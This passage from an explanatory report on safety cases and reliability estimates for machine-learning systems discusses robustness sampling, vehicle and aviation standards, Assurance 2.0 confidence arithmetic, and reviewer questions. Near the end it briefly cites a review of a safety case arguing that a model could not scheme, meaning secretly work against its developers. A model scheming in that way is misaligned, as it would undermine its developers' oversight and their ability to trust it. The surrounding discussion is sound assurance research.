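| Ground, cross sign | 0.989 | 0.985 |
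| Ground, one-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |

For the underwater vehicle, adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification probability even though it reduced precision. For the ground robot, precision fell so much that the training risked making the classifier less reliable. The loss also varied widely between objects, which the average does not show. Precision hardly changed for the cross sign but almost halved for the one-way sign. A safety case would need separate requirements for the objects whose misclassification is dangerous.

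In both studies, the estimates became stable as the researchers sampled more regions, but a stable estimate can still be biased. A third study provided a better check. It examined CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Because CORONET has only 11 inputs, the researchers could compare their method's estimate with one from 100,000 ordinary random samples, and the two agreed. This check was not practical for the vehicles' images.

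The argument covers whether the classifier names an object correctly when the object first comes into view, but not whether the detector locates the object, reacts in time or keeps track of it. Dong and colleagues leave those claims for later work.

### What goes wrong with images

An image from the underwater vehicle has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers in total. Even dividing the range of each number in half would create 2^196,608 cells, almost all of them empty. Dong and colleagues therefore use several shortcuts, each with its own source of error.

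A second network is first trained to compress each image to eight numbers, and the operational profile is estimated from those. Images reconstructed from the numbers keep the main objects but blur the background. That may be acceptable for a barrel in a tank, but a distant pedestrian could disappear with the background.

The method then places a region around each reconstructed image and tests a random selection of these regions. The overall result weights each tested region by how common such images are. Its stated uncertainty comes only from the random selection, because the method treats errors in the operational profile and in the robustness estimates as negligible.

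Errors within a region may also be extremely rare. If the classifier gets one in a million altered images wrong, simple random sampling needs millions of images per region. *Multilevel splitting* instead approaches an error in stages, estimates the probability of each stage given the previous one, and multiplies these probabilities together. Six stages with a probability of 10% each give a probability of one in a million, so with 1,000 samples per stage, about 6,000 samples would be enough.

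Faster sampling does not correct a wrong operational profile. Developers often collect equal numbers of training images for each class, but classes are rarely so balanced in real use. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data or updating the profile during operation. They also list two open problems, which are finding the true label in each region and determining how inputs vary within it.

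### Work since 2021

A later paper, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), addresses the assumption about variation within a region. It proposes a conservative estimate of risk for cases where the distribution of small changes to an input is unknown.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) connects the uncertainty of a running system to its safety case. It expresses the safety argument for an object detector in a formal language, so that software can calculate confidence values for the claims from evidence about the model and its operating conditions.

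The method has also influenced work on language models. HIP-LLM, described in an earlier section, combines operational profiles with sets of priors. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) adds local robustness, which for a language model concerns different wordings of the same task. Suppose the model that reads safety drivers' notes answers one note correctly but misreads 5% of its paraphrases. A benchmark with only the original wording would miss these errors. Zhao proposes a research programme and says that nobody has yet validated the whole method.

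Zhao also distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. A classic study of IBM software found that about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same time. A long list of corrected faults is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate. Developers can still use one set of tests for both purposes if they weight the results to match real use, as in the earlier rain example.

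### What standards and regulators ask for

Dong and colleagues describe several legal rules that set the required level of safety by comparison and leave the method of proof fairly open. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For certain routes to approval, the US Food and Drug Administration requires a new medical device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" comes from British law, and British nuclear regulation makes safety cases mandatory. A Bayesian failure-rate estimate could support an argument under any of these principles, but none of them requires one.

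The main vehicle standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. Salako and Muhammad summarise what each covers.

| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including their software |
| ISO 21448 | Unreasonable risk from functions that are inadequate even without a fault |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | How to apply the other two ISO standards to AI and build convincing safety claims for it |
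| UL 4600 | How to scrutinise the evidence for claims about autonomous systems |

ISO 26262 applies if a broken cable stops the detector's camera, while ISO 21448 applies if the camera and software work as designed but the network fails to recognise a person at dusk. Most of the calibration and failure-rate evidence in earlier sections concerns the second type of failure, and ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on using such evidence for AI components.

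ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and how easily someone could control the situation. The rating determines how rigorous the development and testing must be. The aviation software standard DO-178C similarly has 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level listed, according to slides by Rushby (2017). Meeting such objectives gives only indirect support for a claim about the failure rate.

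Guidance on machine learning is more specific about uncertainty. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked applicants for quantified bounds on how well a model generalises beyond its training data. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant subgroups. Neither document is binding. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also been developing a voluntary technical specification on uncertainty quantification for AI systems.

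Barrett and colleagues found no standard that defines how much assurance is enough for the most capable general-purpose AI models, so developers had to decide for themselves.

### One number for the whole argument

Decision-makers want to know how confident they can be in the whole case, and Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework offers a way to calculate this. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) puts most of its emphasis on rigorous reasoning and an active search for defeaters, and uses numbers only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound.

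Barrett and colleagues applied the framework to part of a safety case for a frontier AI model, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-assisted cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rested on three narrower ones, about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and following an emergency procedure. For illustration, they assigned the narrower claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If the three are independent, the probability that all of them hold is the product, 43%. Whether or not they are independent, the doubts of 40%, 10% and 20% add up to 70%, so the confidence that all three hold is at least 30%.

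The confidence required in each part of an argument rises quickly with the number of parts. To reach 95% confidence in a fragment with seven parts, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each part. With 100 parts, the same calculation requires about 99.95%. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future events.

The same calculation is useful for the pedestrian detector. The 95% confidence in its failure rate assumes that the labels, the operational profile and the independence of the tests are sound. If the assessor has doubts of 2%, 5% and 3% about these, adding them to the remaining 5% gives a total doubt of 15%. The case then supports 85% confidence, and better evidence about the operational profile would help at least as much as more tests.

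Assurance 2.0 also measures how much a piece of evidence contributes, for example by subtracting the prior probability of a claim from its posterior probability. By this measure, the detector's 8,300 tests contributed only five percentage points. Evidence adds most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. A second set of tests on the same roads adds little if everyone expects the same results.

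Critics mainly object that nobody has shown such numbers to be trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposals in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and found little evidence that any of them would work for practising engineers. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or historical study, and some techniques could give implausible results. Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues describe interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

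Hazards that nobody thought of are a particular problem because the calculation adds up only the doubts that someone has written down. If the developers never considered a person lying in the road, the case contains no claim about it and so no doubt to add. They could claim that the hazard list is complete, but they would have little basis for giving that claim a probability. Barrett and colleagues had the same difficulty with new types of cyberattack, which are hard to assess because they are new.

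Dependence between pieces of evidence can be just as misleading. Suppose two tests each leave a 10% doubt about the same claim. If their errors are independent, the combined doubt is 1%. But if both tests use labels from the same contractor, and there is a 5% chance that those labels are wrong in a way that would hide failures, the combined doubt cannot fall much below 5%. Adding doubts is safe when a claim needs all of its parts to be true, but multiplying the doubts left by several tests of one claim requires evidence that the tests' errors are independent.

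Barrett and colleagues tried to make the probabilities less subjective by using language models as the experts in a *Delphi* process, a structured way of collecting and revising expert estimates. They ran the process ten times and reported the mean and spread. This makes the method easier to reproduce, but ten similar answers may all contain the same mistake (see the earlier section on repeated sampling).

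The two sides disagree less than it first appears. The slides *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, on a project that uses Assurance 2.0, say that probabilistic doubt is for tracking weak parts of an argument, comparing arguments and assessing residual risk, not for overall decisions. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can capture confidence. They advise that a case meant to establish a probability should include that probability as a claim, with a direct argument for it. A failure-rate bound for the detector fits this advice well because engineers can inspect the tests behind it. A single percentage for the whole vehicle would mix measured rates with guesses. Herd and colleagues report that industry already avoids this by using numbers for selected components and qualitative reasoning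 for the rest.

Developers still need to assess the remaining risk of each known hazard. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or secretly work against its developers. The review calls for a clear definition of the system, including its tools and operating environment, a classification of how critical each hazard is, and a quantitative summary showing that the risk from each identified hazard falls below its target. Developers can provide such a summary without claiming a probability that the whole argument is right.

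Outside reviewers may also find what a calculation leaves out. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system whose external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers' mindset, since they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

### Questions for a reviewer

1. Which software version, roads and conditions does the main claim cover, and does all the evidence come from them?
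2. Who looked for hazards, and did they include people with no interest in the system's approval?
3. Who set the target for the whole system, and is it a legal requirement, a recommendation or the developer's own choice?
4. Where does the fault tree assume that failures are independent? Did the developers measure the backup's failure rate on cases that the main detector missed?
5. What counts as a failure, who decides whether one occurred, and do the logs separate misses from false alarms?
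6. Is the confidence calibrated near the probability at which the vehicle changes its action, and how many labelled cases show this for each important condition?
7. How many dangerous inputs does the monitor miss, how often does it raise a false alarm, and what does the vehicle do after an alarm?
8. How much does the failure-rate bound change under other defensible priors, and did any evidence count both towards the prior and as a test?
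9. If the developers used a robustness-based estimate, who supplied the labels for regions without data, and why does the estimate differ from the ordinary test error?
10. Which pieces of evidence rely on the same labels, simulator or test routes?
11. Which serious doubts have no number, and who accepted them?
12. What result after deployment would make the company restrict or withdraw the system, and who has the authority to do it?
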